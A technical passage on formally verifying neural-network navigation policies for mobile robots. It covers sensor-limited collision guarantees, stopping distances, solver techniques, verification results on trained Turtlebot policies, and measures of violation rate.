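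$$\pi(o)\notin\bigcup_{s\in S(o)} C(s).$$

To guarantee that no collision happens, a property over sensor readings must forbid every action that is unsafe in at least one state that could have produced those readings. For example, an empty floor and the same floor with a chair leg that the sensors miss produce identical readings. The property must therefore forbid driving forward in both cases, even though it is the right choice on the empty floor.

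Requiring an action to be safe for every obstacle layout consistent with the sensor readings can forbid all movement if nothing is assumed about obstacles. Whatever the readings, a thin post could stand against the robot's front edge between two beams. Other posts could stand beside its corners, where they would block a turn, or behind it, where it has no beams. Only standing still would then be safe, and if obstacles can move, even that is unsafe because one could hit the robot.

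A policy that chooses randomly has the same problem, since every action it might draw has to be safe in every state in $S(o)$. A policy with memory can rule out some states using earlier readings. *Unified Planning–Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (Deowan and Kelasidi, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that does this by building a map from sonar. But memory helps only if an earlier beam crossed the obstacle, and on a straight approach no beam crosses the chair leg.

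This limit comes from what the readings contain, so more training or a faster verifier can't remove it. The engineer has to make $S(o)$ smaller, either with better sensors or with assumptions about the surroundings. For example, assuming that no obstacle is narrower than 12 cm rules out the chair leg, so the property can allow the robot to drive when the readings are clear. The guarantee then holds only where the assumption is true.

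### Stopping in time

The nine-number observation also leaves out the robot's speed. This doesn't matter for the discrete Turtlebot if each 5 cm step ends at rest. With continuous speeds, the robot may end a step still moving and too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced that term for states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away, where no steering or braking can prevent the crash. At low speeds there are few such states besides the collisions themselves, but their number grows quickly with speed.

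A robot that moves at speed $v$, takes up to $\tau$ seconds to react and then brakes at a rate $b$ needs a stopping distance of

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With speed $v=0.2$ m/s, reaction delay $\tau=0.1$ s and braking deceleration $b=0.5$ m/s², the stopping distance $v\tau+v^2/(2b)$ is $0.02+0.04=0.06$ m. At twice the speed it is 0.20 m. The policy receives the same readings at rest and at full speed, so a property over those readings has to allow for the stopping distance at full speed.

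Corsi and colleagues' rules for continuous speeds compare the free distance with the distance the robot travels in one step. The rules have no separate braking term, so they prevent later collisions only if the robot can stop by the end of the step or if the constant 0.17 leaves enough room to stop.

*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) proposes three criteria for safe movement: a robot should take account of its own dynamics, how the objects around it will move, and an unlimited stretch of future time. Fraichard adds that in static surroundings a finite lookahead, as long as the robot's stopping time, is enough, because nothing can hit a robot that has stopped. A property about one decision can therefore support a guarantee for runs of any length. If each decision leaves the robot enough room to stop, it can still stop when the next decision comes, and the same reasoning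 applies at every later step.

### A guarantee with numbers

The seven-beam robot can have a real collision guarantee under the following assumptions:

- It either drives straight forward at up to 0.2 m/s or turns on the spot, and it starts clear of all obstacles.
- It makes a decision at least every 0.1 s and brakes at 0.5 m/s² or more when the policy's forward speed is zero or negative. It never reverses.
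- All obstacles are static, reach the height of the lidar, and are either straight walls or round posts at least 12.1 cm across.
- Each reading is within 1 cm of the true distance.

The robot's body always fits within a circle of radius 11.3 cm centered on the lidar. With a stopping distance of 6 cm, the robot has to react while the nearest surface is still at least $0.113+0.06=0.173$ m from the lidar.

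The minimum width comes from the requirement that some beam hits the obstacle by then. A post of radius $a$ whose nearest point is 0.173 m away has its centre at $0.173+a$. In the worst case it stands midway between two beams, and they reach it only if

$$(0.173+a)\sin 15°\le a,$$

which gives $a\ge 0.0604$ m, or a diameter of 12.1 cm. A beam that just grazes this smallest post reads $(0.173+0.0604)\cos 15°=0.225$ m. Adding 1 cm for sensor error and rounding up gives a threshold of 0.24 m. Wider posts and walls produce lower readings at the same distance, so the threshold covers them too.

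The rule is that the robot must not drive forward if any beam reads 0.24 m or less. Checking this takes seven queries, one per beam, each with the precondition $x_i\le 0.24$ and the unsafe output condition $y_0>0$. If all seven return UNSAT, every surface ahead is more than 0.173 m from the lidar whenever the policy drives forward. The robot travels at most 2 cm before its next decision and 4 cm while braking, so it stops before the circle reaches anything.

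The guarantee restricts where the robot can go. In a corridor 45 cm wide, the sideways beams read at most 22.5 cm when the robot is in the middle, so a robot less than 18 cm wide may not drive forward at all. Closer beams reduce the loss:

| | Beams 30° apart | Beams 15° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest post covered | 12.1 cm | 5.2 cm |
| Reading at which the robot must brake | 24 cm | 21 cm |
| Corridor width needed | over 48 cm | over 42 cm |

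The numbers also depend on the shape of the obstacles. If the corner of a large box points at the robot between two beams 30° apart, the beams hit the box behind the corner, so the threshold has to rise to about 26 cm. A 5 cm table leg invalidates the guarantee altogether for the robot with 30° beam spacing. The verifier would still return UNSAT in both cases because it checks only the network.

### Machine-checked proofs for ground robots

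The argument above is short enough to check by hand. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2017), Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues proved more general versions with KeYmaera X, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their models combine the robot's discrete decisions with its continuous movement along arcs.

For static obstacles, the robot may choose a new arc and accelerate only if

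$$\lVert p-o\rVert_\infty>\frac{s^2}{2b}+\left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon s\right),$$

where $p$ and $o$ are the positions of the robot and the obstacle, $s$ is the current speed, $A$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ the braking rate and $\varepsilon$ the longest time between decisions. If $A=0$, the right-hand side is the stopping distance from before. If the example robot can also speed up at 0.5 m/s² between decisions, the distance rises from 6 to 8.5 cm. The left-hand side is the larger of the distances along the two coordinate axes. This simplifies the proof but can require up to 41% more room than the straight-line distance would.

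The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the run. The invariant is that the distance to any obstacle exceeds the braking distance $s^2/(2b)$. Mitsch and colleagues show that it holds at the start, that every permitted decision and the movement after it preserve it, and that it rules out contact. They use symbols instead of numbers, so one proof covers robots with any speed and brakes. The proof applies to any controller that makes only permitted decisions, including a neural network. Verifying a property of the network can establish that it never outputs a forbidden movement.

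The proofs also extend to imperfect sensors and brakes. An error in the measured position increases the required distance by the size of the error. If the measured speed is uncertain, the calculation must use the highest speed the robot might have, so an error of 0.02 m/s raises the required distance in the example from 6 cm to 7 cm. If the brakes may deliver only half their rated force, for instance on a slippery floor, the distance becomes 10 cm.

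But the proofs assume that the robot knows where the obstacle is. Mitsch and colleagues take $o$ to be the closest point on the obstacle's perimeter and note that this suits the dense points from a lidar. With seven beams, the closest measured point can lie several centimetres behind the obstacle's actual closest point, or the beams may miss the obstacle entirely. To apply the proofs to such a robot, an engineer has to add a calculation like the one above for the minimum width.

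### Moving obstacles and passive safety

If obstacles can move at up to a speed $V$, the robot has to allow for how far they travel before it stops. With no acceleration, this adds $V(\varepsilon+s/b)$ to the distance. The example robot needs half a second to stop, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in that time. Adding the robot's own 6 cm and the radius of its circle gives 0.87 m from the lidar. At that distance, a round object up to 61 cm across can hide between beams 30° apart, and one up to 26 cm across can hide between beams 15° apart. A lidar less than 20 cm above the floor would detect only a person's legs, and a leg is much narrower than either limit, so neither arrangement can support a guarantee near people, however strict the rule.

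Better sensors would not be enough to guarantee safety. In *Motion Safety with People*, Fraichard (2015) argues that no robot can guarantee to avoid every collision among people, because it would have to allow for every movement a person might make. A walker could be anywhere within 7 m after five seconds, and eventually anywhere in the building. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, so the robot has no strategy that is certain to avoid a collision.

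A robot that avoids all inevitable collision states in a crowd has to stop and wait too often, so *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff et al.) instead estimates the probability of a collision from each state. Fraichard objects that this can reduce the risk but gives no strict guarantee. He prefers a weaker requirement that a robot can meet, called passive safety, under which the robot must be at rest if a collision happens. If everything that moves follows this rule, there are no collisions.

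Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, developed passive safety for robots that see only part of their surroundings. They replaced inevitable collision states with braking inevitable collision states, from which the robot can't come to rest before a collision. Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for their models and expressed it as

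$$s\neq 0\;\rightarrow\;\lVert p-o\rVert>0,$$

which requires a positive distance to every obstacle only while the robot is moving.

Passive safety allows a robot to stop right in front of someone who can't avoid it, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger version, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. A person who walks at 1.4 m/s, reacts in half a second and slows down at 2 m/s² needs 1.19 m. The Turtlebot can't guarantee that much room because its readings don't extend beyond one metre.

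A version called passive orientation safety suits a robot that has no sensors behind it. The robot has to avoid obstacles in its field of view and be able to stop before it leaves the area it has seen. Other moving obstacles have to avoid hitting it from outside that area. This is closer to the Turtlebot's situation, but the proof assumes that the robot sees everything within its field of view, so it doesn't cover obstacles in the gaps between the Turtlebot's beams.

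People's behavior also affects how much we can infer from a good safety record. In his 2007 paper, Fraichard examined the collision-avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and found that each method violated at least one of his three criteria. Yet the machines had run in crowded places without noticeable collision problems. He conjectured that the people around them had avoided the machines. If so, those records are weak evidence of how the machines would perform near a parked trolley or someone looking at a phone.

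### Readings that no real place produces

A precondition can also cover too much. It usually limits each input separately, so it may include combinations of readings that never occur. An UNSAT answer is still valid, because it covers the real observations along with the impossible ones, but a SAT answer may be a false alarm if its counterexample is one of the impossible ones.

Amir and colleagues reply to this objection that a mapless robot can meet any arrangement of obstacles, and therefore any sensor reading. This is correct for the seven-beam Turtlebot as long as obstacles can be thin. Someone could reproduce any observation in the forward-collision precondition by placing a thin post on each beam at the right distance and choosing the target to match.

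In a particular building, though, most of these observations may be impossible. In an empty rectangular room, the limit calculated earlier for a flat wall applies whichever way the robot faces. There, the forward-collision property covers only front readings between 17.3 and 18.5 cm, and a neighbouring beam must then read between 20 and 21.4 cm. Such observations make up less than half a percent of the precondition's volume. A counterexample from the rest of that volume is harmless in this room, but it could matter if someone brings in a chair.

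The reply therefore depends on the same thin obstacles that rule out a collision guarantee. An engineer who assumes wide obstacles to obtain the guarantee can't also claim that every combination of readings is possible. For example, if all obstacles are round and at least 37 cm across, a front reading below 18.5 cm means that at least one neighbouring beam also hits the obstacle, so the beams on either side can't both measure a metre of free space.

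The reply also fails when the inputs repeat the same information. Kim and colleagues' robot receives its own position, the target's position and its heading, along with the target's relative angle and distance, which follow from the other three. If the precondition lets each input vary freely, it includes cases where the robot and target have the same position but the distance input is one metre. In Particle World, the agent receives both its position and its distance to the nearest obstacle on each side, so letting these vary freely would include an agent next to the left-hand wall with a long free distance to its left. The engineer can exclude such contradictions by constraining the inputs to agree or by leaving out the redundant ones.

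Some sensor readings are possible but never occur in practice because the policy doesn't steer the robot to the places that produce them. A violation on such a reading is harmless as long as the robot never starts in one of those places. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their check that every state has a permitted action. The check includes states a shielded robot can't reach, so it may reject a set of rules that would work. Determining which states the robot can reach requires following the closed loop over many steps.

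Keeping the precondition broad and examining each counterexample is safer than removing all doubtful readings. If a removed reading occurs in practice, the proof does not cover that situation. This can happen even with readings that the geometry of the room would exclude, because reflections and sensor noise can produce them. Leaving in an unnecessary reading can cause a false alarm, but an engineer can check for this by using the counterexample's seven distances to place obstacles in a simulator, then judging whether such a place could exist and whether the robot really collides there.

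## Solver checks of single decisions in trained networks

A verifier either finds a counterexample, which people can then check for realism, or proves that none exists. This usually takes seconds for a single decision by a small network. Researchers have checked hundreds of trained navigation policies this way, and almost all violated at least one collision property, including policies that rarely collided in trial runs.

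### How a verifier reaches its answer

The invented network with front reading $d$ and target distance $g$ is small enough to show each technique on paper. Its forward speed is

$$v=\max(0,\;5d+g-1)-\max(0,\;g-5d)-0.5 .$$

Suppose the robot must not advance when $d\le 0.14$, whatever the value of $g$ between 0 and 1.

Each ReLU has two cases. If its input is positive, the ReLU is on and passes the input through. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we fix the case of every ReLU, the speed becomes a linear formula, and a solver for linear inequalities can find its maximum:

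| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Speed | Highest speed for $d\le 0.14$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $10d-1.5$ | −0.1 |
| on | off | $5d+g-1.5$ | −0.1 |
| off | on | $5d-g-0.5$ | −0.5 |
| off | off | $-0.5$ | −0.5 |

The speed is negative in all four cases, so the answer is UNSAT. If the precondition included readings above 0.15, where $10d-1.5$ is positive, the answer would be SAT and the property would fail.

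With 32 ReLUs there are too many cases to go through one by one, so verifiers try to rule out many at once. Linear relaxation does this by replacing the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In the example, the input of the first ReLU lies between −1 and 0.7. A line from the point $(-1,0)$ to the point $(0.7,0.7)$ is never below the ReLU's graph, so the first ReLU outputs at most $0.412\,(5d+g)$. For the second ReLU we need a lower bound, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. If we choose the slope 0.412 as well, the terms with $g$ cancel:

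$$v\;\le\;0.412\,(5d+g)-0.412\,(g-5d)-0.5\;=\;4.12\,d-0.5\;\le\;0.08 .$$

This bound is slightly too high to prove the property. With the limit at $d\le 0.12$, the same method gives $v\le -0.05$ and proves it in one step, whereas the simpler bounds used earlier needed a split.

The bound for $d\le 0.12$ depends on the slope chosen for the second ReLU, and would be positive with slope 0 or 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which tunes such slopes by gradient ascent on far larger networks.

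When relaxation alone is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. For $d\le 0.14$, splitting only the first ReLU is enough. If that ReLU is on, its output is exactly $5d+g-1$, and a slope of 1 for the second ReLU gives $v\le 10d-1.5\le -0.1$. If it is off, $v\le -0.5$. The verifier therefore checks two cases instead of four, and the saving can be very large on a real network.

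The verifier can also divide the input region. If we cut it at $g=0.7$, the second ReLU is always on in the upper half, because $5d$ is at most 0.7. Only the first ReLU still needs an approximating line, and the bound falls to −0.01. In the lower half, the first ReLU outputs at most 0.4, so $v\le -0.1$. Dividing the inputs works well when there are few of them, but halving each of the Turtlebot's nine inputs once produces 512 pieces. PyRAT, another competition entrant, splits the inputs for small problems and the ReLUs for larger networks.

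### Running time, soundness and completeness

An engineer can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it once. Finding a counterexample, or proving that none exists, can take far longer. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete, and Corsi and colleagues give this as the reason engineers usually reserve verification for safety-critical tasks. ReLUs can act as yes-or-no switches, so a network can encode a logic puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does that.

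NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular query may still be fast. A narrow precondition often leaves most ReLUs always on or always off.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns UNSAT. It is complete if it always returns SAT or UNSAT, given enough time and memory. Linear relaxation without splitting is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes ends with an inconclusive bound like the 0.08 above. Adding exhaustive splitting makes it complete. Marabou, the verifier that Amir and colleagues used for the Turtlebot, is sound and complete, but it can still run out of time.

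Some tools are unsound. SobolBox, which also entered the 2026 competition, samples the network's outputs, searches near the extremes, and reports UNSAT if the outputs it has found exclude a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". An engineer who wants a proof should check whether a tool's UNSAT answers are sound.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation in a way that could also mislead. It describes a method that computes a range containing every possible output, and it counts a violation only if the whole range lies in the unsafe region. Under that definition, a policy that drives at the obstacle for half of the observations in the precondition would not count as a violation. A safety proof requires that the range not overlap the unsafe region at all. If it overlaps partly, the verifier has to split further.

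### Three collision properties on 780 networks

Amir and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to use off-the-shelf verifiers to find unsafe controllers for a real robot. They trained Turtlebot policies with DDQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action; Reinforce, which adjusts the policy directly; and PPO, which combines the two. For each algorithm, they used 52 random seeds and saved five networks per seed at different stages of training. They kept only networks that reached the target in at least 96% of training episodes, 780 in all.

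They then asked Marabou about the forward, left and right collision properties for every network, which makes 2,340 queries. Most took seconds. The table shows how many of the 260 networks per algorithm broke each property:

| Algorithm | Forward | Left | Right | At least one | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 248 | 259 | 258 | 260 | 0 |
| Reinforce | 254 | 255 | 252 | 256 | 4 |
| PPO | 197 | 196 | 207 | 236 | 24 |
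| Total | 699 | 710 | 717 | 752 | 28 |

All of the networks had looked good in training, but 96% of them broke at least one property. The counts don't measure how many bad observations each network has or how often the robot would encounter one.

Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if forward outscored the other actions by their slack margin, so some of the 28 networks that passed may still choose forward by a smaller gap. With a margin of zero, the number of failures could rise but not fall. The 780 networks come from only 156 independent training runs, because the five networks from each seed are snapshots of the same run.

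PPO produced the most networks that passed. Amir and colleagues take this to mean that PPO's policies handle rare situations better, not that they perform better in general. When they added three properties about turning in endless loops, only two of the 780 networks passed every check, and both were trained with PPO.

A policy can satisfy all three collision properties by never driving forward, so Amir and colleagues also checked for excessive caution. They used the verifier in a binary search for the shortest distance at which the policy could choose forward with an obstacle straight ahead. Searching from 0.18 m to 1 m with a precision of 1 cm takes about seven queries per network. One of the two surviving networks could drive forward with the obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m away. The other never did so when the obstacle was closer than 0.88 m, so it may fail to reach a target with an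 obstacle just behind it.

### What a gradient attack finds

A gradient attack can look for violations with less computation. It starts from one observation, calculates how each input affects the forward score's lead, and nudges every input in the direction that increases this lead. After many small steps, it may reach an observation where forward wins. If it doesn't, we still don't know whether the property holds, because a violation could exist elsewhere.

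Amir and colleagues ran such an attack, the Basic Iterative Method, on all 780 networks with the same properties and slack margins:

| Algorithm | Violations found by the attack | Violations found by the verifier | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

The violations that the attack missed distort the comparison between training algorithms. The verifier found almost the same number of violations for DDQN and Reinforce, but the attack found far fewer for DDQN, so an engineer relying on the attack would have wrongly concluded that DDQN was much safer.

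A stronger attack would have narrowed the gap. Amir and colleagues started each attack once, from the centre of the precondition, and ran it for 40 steps of 0.01, so no input could move by more than 0.4. The target's angle, which ranges from 0 to 1, therefore stayed between 0.1 and 0.9. Some of the missed violations may lie outside that range, and restarting from many random points might have found others. But no attack could have replaced the verifier for the 214 queries it found UNSAT.

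The two methods also work well together. Several tools in the 2026 competition first search for a counterexample with an attack or random samples, and attempt a proof only if they find none.

### Continuous steps: no collisions in 100 trials

In their study of shielding, Corsi and colleagues ran a similar check on agents that choose the length of their own steps. They used PPO to train more than 250 agents for the Particle World arena and selected the five that performed best. These five reached the target in 91 to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. Yet the verifier returned SAT for all five, meaning that each agent would move further towards an obstacle than the measured free distance for at least one input. Corsi and colleagues add that none of the hundreds of agents they analyzed was safe for every input.

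A hundred trials without a collision are weak evidence of safety. Corsi and colleagues later ran the same five agents without a shield and recorded collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62%. If those are shares of episodes, an agent with the highest rate would have a 54% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, and one with the lowest rate would have an 81% chance.

So the agents did have a real fault, which the verifier detected and the first trials had missed. But the verifier returned SAT for all five, although their collision rates differed by a factor of three. SAT means that a violating input exists, but it takes other measurements to show how often a policy encounters one.

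The rule is also very strict close to an obstacle. If a sensor reads zero, any step in that direction breaks the rule. The longest possible step is 0.055, so violations can occur only at readings below that. A counterexample could also combine a position and distances that contradict each other. The collision rates show that the agents did collide, but not that they collided at the inputs the verifier returned.

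For the robot with seven lidar beams and continuous speeds, Corsi and colleagues saved time by using a sampling method with a probabilistic guarantee instead of the exact verification. Their result for the five agents therefore doesn't directly apply to a robot that can drive between its beams.

### Choosing a solver

Verifiers have improved a lot since Amir and colleagues ran Marabou. Marzari and colleagues compared current verifiers on networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) and on policies for balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and guiding an aircraft into formation. All of these policies choose from a short list of actions. In each query, the verifier checked whether a limited amount of sensor noise could change the policy's choice in a given state.

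On ACAS Xu, many tools performed about equally well. On the other policies, tools based on linear relaxation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl were the most promising. Marzari and colleagues still recommend solvers that search for a concrete violation, such as Marabou, for finding out why a policy fails.

None of these tasks involves lidar, and the ranking may not hold for collision properties. A sensor-noise property covers a small region around one state, where few ReLUs can switch on or off. The Turtlebot's forward-collision property lets six beams vary between 20 cm and one metre and the target lie in any direction, so many more ReLUs can switch. An engineer should test a few tools on the actual property before choosing one.

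Most of the tools in the survey check single decisions, an approach Marzari and colleagues call step-wise verification. This approach needs no model of the surroundings, and its tools are mature. Multi-step verification follows the policy and its surroundings over time. The survey lists only three such methods and notes that there are no standard benchmarks for comparing them.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition, also includes networks used for control:

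| Benchmark | Purpose of the network | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | Queries in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN | steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 4 | 203,000 | 60 |
| LSNC-ReLU | keeping a simulated quadrotor stable | 6 | 275 | 80 |
| Cersyve | certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 |

The Turtlebot network has nine inputs and 483 parameters, which is within or close to the range of these benchmarks, so its size is unlikely to prevent an engineer from checking its single decisions. The 2026 competition also added 50 queries about adaptive cruise control but had no benchmark for lidar navigation.

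Two of the benchmarks contain useful tricks for continuous speeds. LinearizeNN has to compare outputs with inputs, so it adds connections that carry the inputs to the output layer, much like the extra output $z$ described earlier. A benchmark for power grids needs sines and cosines, which the VNN-LIB format lacks, so it builds these functions into the network. An engineer could build in the driving rule of Kim and colleagues the same way, so that the extended network calculates whether the robot drives too far. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept trigonometric functions but may need more splitting to bound them.

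Competition results also give some idea of how far to trust the tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won in 2026 and the year before. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

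Until 2025, the organizers allowed small numerical errors in these counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could let two contradictory answers both count as correct, because loosening the bounds slightly can turn an UNSAT problem into a SAT one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the precondition exactly. If its output misses the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer refutes another tool's UNSAT answer.

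Verifiers can also have bugs. Agate, which finished last in 2026, produced invalid counterexamples because of a late programming error. An engineer can catch such a mistake by running the network once on the reported input. A wrong UNSAT is harder to notice, so important UNSAT answers are worth confirming with a second, independently written verifier.

### Bounding two speeds under sensor noise

He and colleagues applied a verifier to a lidar policy with continuous speeds. Their method, VIA, trains the policy to limit the cost of the worst 10% of episodes, then checks the trained policy. The simulated TurtleBot3 moves among eight cylindrical obstacles in a 10 by 10 m arena. The network receives 26 numbers, including 20 lidar readings, the target's distance and angle, the robot's previous speeds, and a running safety budget.

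The check starts from an observation that the robot encountered during a run. He and colleagues assume that each input $s_i$ may be wrong by up to 0.01, so that the network actually receives

$$\tilde{s}_i=s_i+0.01\,z_i,\qquad -1\le z_i\le 1 .$$

A tool called POLAR then calculates how far these errors can change the two speeds. It represents each neuron's value as a polynomial in the variables $z_i$ plus an interval that covers the approximation error. Because the polynomials record which errors affect which neurons, errors that cancel out don't widen the result. POLAR outputs a guaranteed range for each speed, and these ranges were on average 0.019 m/s wide for the forward speed and 0.087 rad/s wide for the turning speed.

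Approximation errors build up as the network grows, which is why hidden layers were limited to 26 neurons. Even at that size, POLAR took about 2.5 seconds per state on ten processor threads, or almost four minutes for a typical run. That is fast enough to test a policy in advance but far too slow to check decisions while the robot drives.

To decide whether a state is safe, He and colleagues combine the lowest, middle and highest values of each speed into nine movements. They simulate each movement over one control interval and require the robot to stay more than 0.4 m from every obstacle. They point out that only the speed ranges are proved, since testing nine movements can't rule out a collision at a pair of speeds in between. With ranges this narrow, the movements differ little, so this gap in the proof is probably small.

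A more important limitation is that the simulation compares the movements with the true map of the arena, which the robot doesn't have. This avoids the problem of obstacles hidden between beams, but means the result applies only to that arena and those runs. A property over sensor readings covers every observation that satisfies its precondition, wherever the robot is.

The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass the check. A run counts as a collision as soon as the robot comes within 0.4 m of an obstacle. The table compares VIA with three of the six other training methods:

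| Training method | Runs with a collision | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no safety constraint) | 15.0% | – | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

The order of RCPO and VIA depends on whether we compare average cost or safety rate. But the safety rate can also be misleading, since TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO and still had a higher safety rate. TD3's safety rate was only 0.7 percentage points below VIA's, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs with the same method.

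This is because the check covers only the next control interval, and the robot spends most of a run away from obstacles. Even in VIA's runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states passed. A typical run has about 90 states, so a safety rate of 99.1% still means almost one failed state per run on average.

Because the states come from actual runs, the safety rate reflects what the robot usually encounters, unlike a SAT or UNSAT answer for a whole precondition. But the rate leaves out every observation those runs didn't produce, and the rare collisions that verification is supposed to find may well start from those observations.

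## Measuring how much of the input region is unsafe

A verifier returns SAT whether a policy violates a property in a small part of the precondition or in half of it, which makes policies hard to compare. For instance, an engineer can't use the SAT results for the 752 Turtlebot networks that failed to determine which is the least unsafe.

The violation rate measures the difference. It is the volume of the violating inputs divided by the volume of the precondition:

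$$\text{VR}=\frac{\text{vol}\{x:\;P(x)\wedge Q(N(x))\}}{\text{vol}\{x:\;P(x)\}} .$$

The invented network with front reading $d$ and target distance $g$ drives forward when $d>0.15$ and $5d+g>1.5$. These inputs make up 9.4% of the region under the precondition $d\le 0.2$ and 1.7% under $d\le 0.16$, but the verifier returns SAT in both cases.

The rate also depends on which precondition the engineer chooses. If the precondition covers only readings between 0.15 and 0.2, the same violating inputs make up 37.5% of it. Violation rates are therefore comparable only between policies tested on the same precondition.

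### From splitting to counting

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli introduced the violation rate together with ProVe, the tool that computes it. ProVe splits the region into boxes, bounds the outputs for each box, and adds up the volume of the boxes in which every input breaks the property. The boxes are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once.

However often ProVe splits the input region, some boxes still contain both safe and unsafe inputs, so the user has to set a minimum box size. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli used the lidar's precision for a Turtlebot with 11 beams, since the robot can't distinguish readings closer together than that.

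The violation rate was low early in training because the untrained robot mostly stayed where it was. It rose again near the end, when the robot learned to take shorter and riskier paths. Policies with the same success rate often had quite different violation rates.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to count violating inputs exactly with any sound and complete verifier. The algorithm uses the verifier to check whether each box contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If a box contains both, the algorithm splits it.

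Their example is a small network whose two inputs lie between 0 and 1 and whose output should never be negative. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01 there are $101\times 101=10{,}201$ possible inputs. Three splits are enough to separate the safe inputs from the others:

| First input | Second input | Grid points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–1.00 | 0–1.00 | 5,151 | all violate |
| 0–0.49 | 0.50–1.00 | 2,550 | all violate |
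| 0.25–0.49 | 0–0.49 | 1,250 | all violate |
| 0–0.24 | 0–0.49 | 1,250 | all safe |

The violating points add up to 8,951, so the violation rate is 87.7%. The whole calculation takes 13 verifier calls.

Exact counting takes far longer on larger problems. The exact counter took more than three hours for each network with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

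### Why exact counting is so hard

Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in #P (read "sharp P"), the class of counting versions of yes-or-no problems in NP.

The proof turns a logic formula into a network. Take the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true). A single ReLU can evaluate it:

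$$y=1-\max\big(0,\;1-(a+b+(1-c))\big).$$

This gives 0 if $a=b=0$ and $c=1$, and 1 in the other seven cases. For a formula with $k$ clauses, the network adds up $k$ such values, and the total is $k$ only if every clause is true. If we declare the output $k$ unsafe, each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violating inputs would therefore let us quickly count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows how to do that. Trying every assignment would take about $10^{15}$ checks for a formula with 50 variables.

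Approximating the count is still NP-hard if the error must be proportional to the true count. An estimate that is always within a factor of two is zero exactly when there are no violations, so computing it would also solve the original NP-complete problem of deciding whether any violation exists.

CountingProVe, an approximate method from the same paper, repeatedly splits the region so that about half of the known violations fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. After $s$ splits, it counts the violations in the small box that remains and multiplies by $2^s$. Each violating point has probability $2^{-s}$ of being in that box, so the estimate is correct on average even if the splits are uneven. To get a lower bound, the algorithm repeats the whole procedure 350 times, shrinks each estimate slightly, and takes the smallest. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

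For one aircraft collision-avoidance network (ACAS Xu), this took four hours and put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. For another, which satisfies its property, the interval was 0% to 2.26%. Corsi and colleagues therefore switched to an exact tool whenever CountingProVe reported less than about 1%.

### What random samples can establish

A simpler method is to draw observations uniformly from the precondition, run the network on each, and record the share that violates the property. For the same aircraft network, testing a million samples took half a second and gave a violation rate of 2.65%. The margin of error at 99% confidence is about 0.04 percentage points, which gives a far narrower interval than CountingProVe's.

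Often there are no violations in the sample. Suppose the true unsafe share is $p$ or more. Each sample then misses the unsafe inputs with a probability of at most $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all miss them with a probability of at most $(1-p)^n$. If we see no violation, we can say that the unsafe share is below $p$ with confidence

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

For $n=3{,}000$ and $p=0.1\%$, this is $1-0.999^{3000}\approx 0.95$. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 4,603 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, so the method scales to policies that no exact verifier could handle.

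When a policy has many inputs, an unsafe region that takes up 0.1% of the precondition can still span much of each input's range. With nine inputs, a box of that volume can span 46% of every input's range, since $0.46^9\approx 0.001$. With 17 inputs, it can span 67%.

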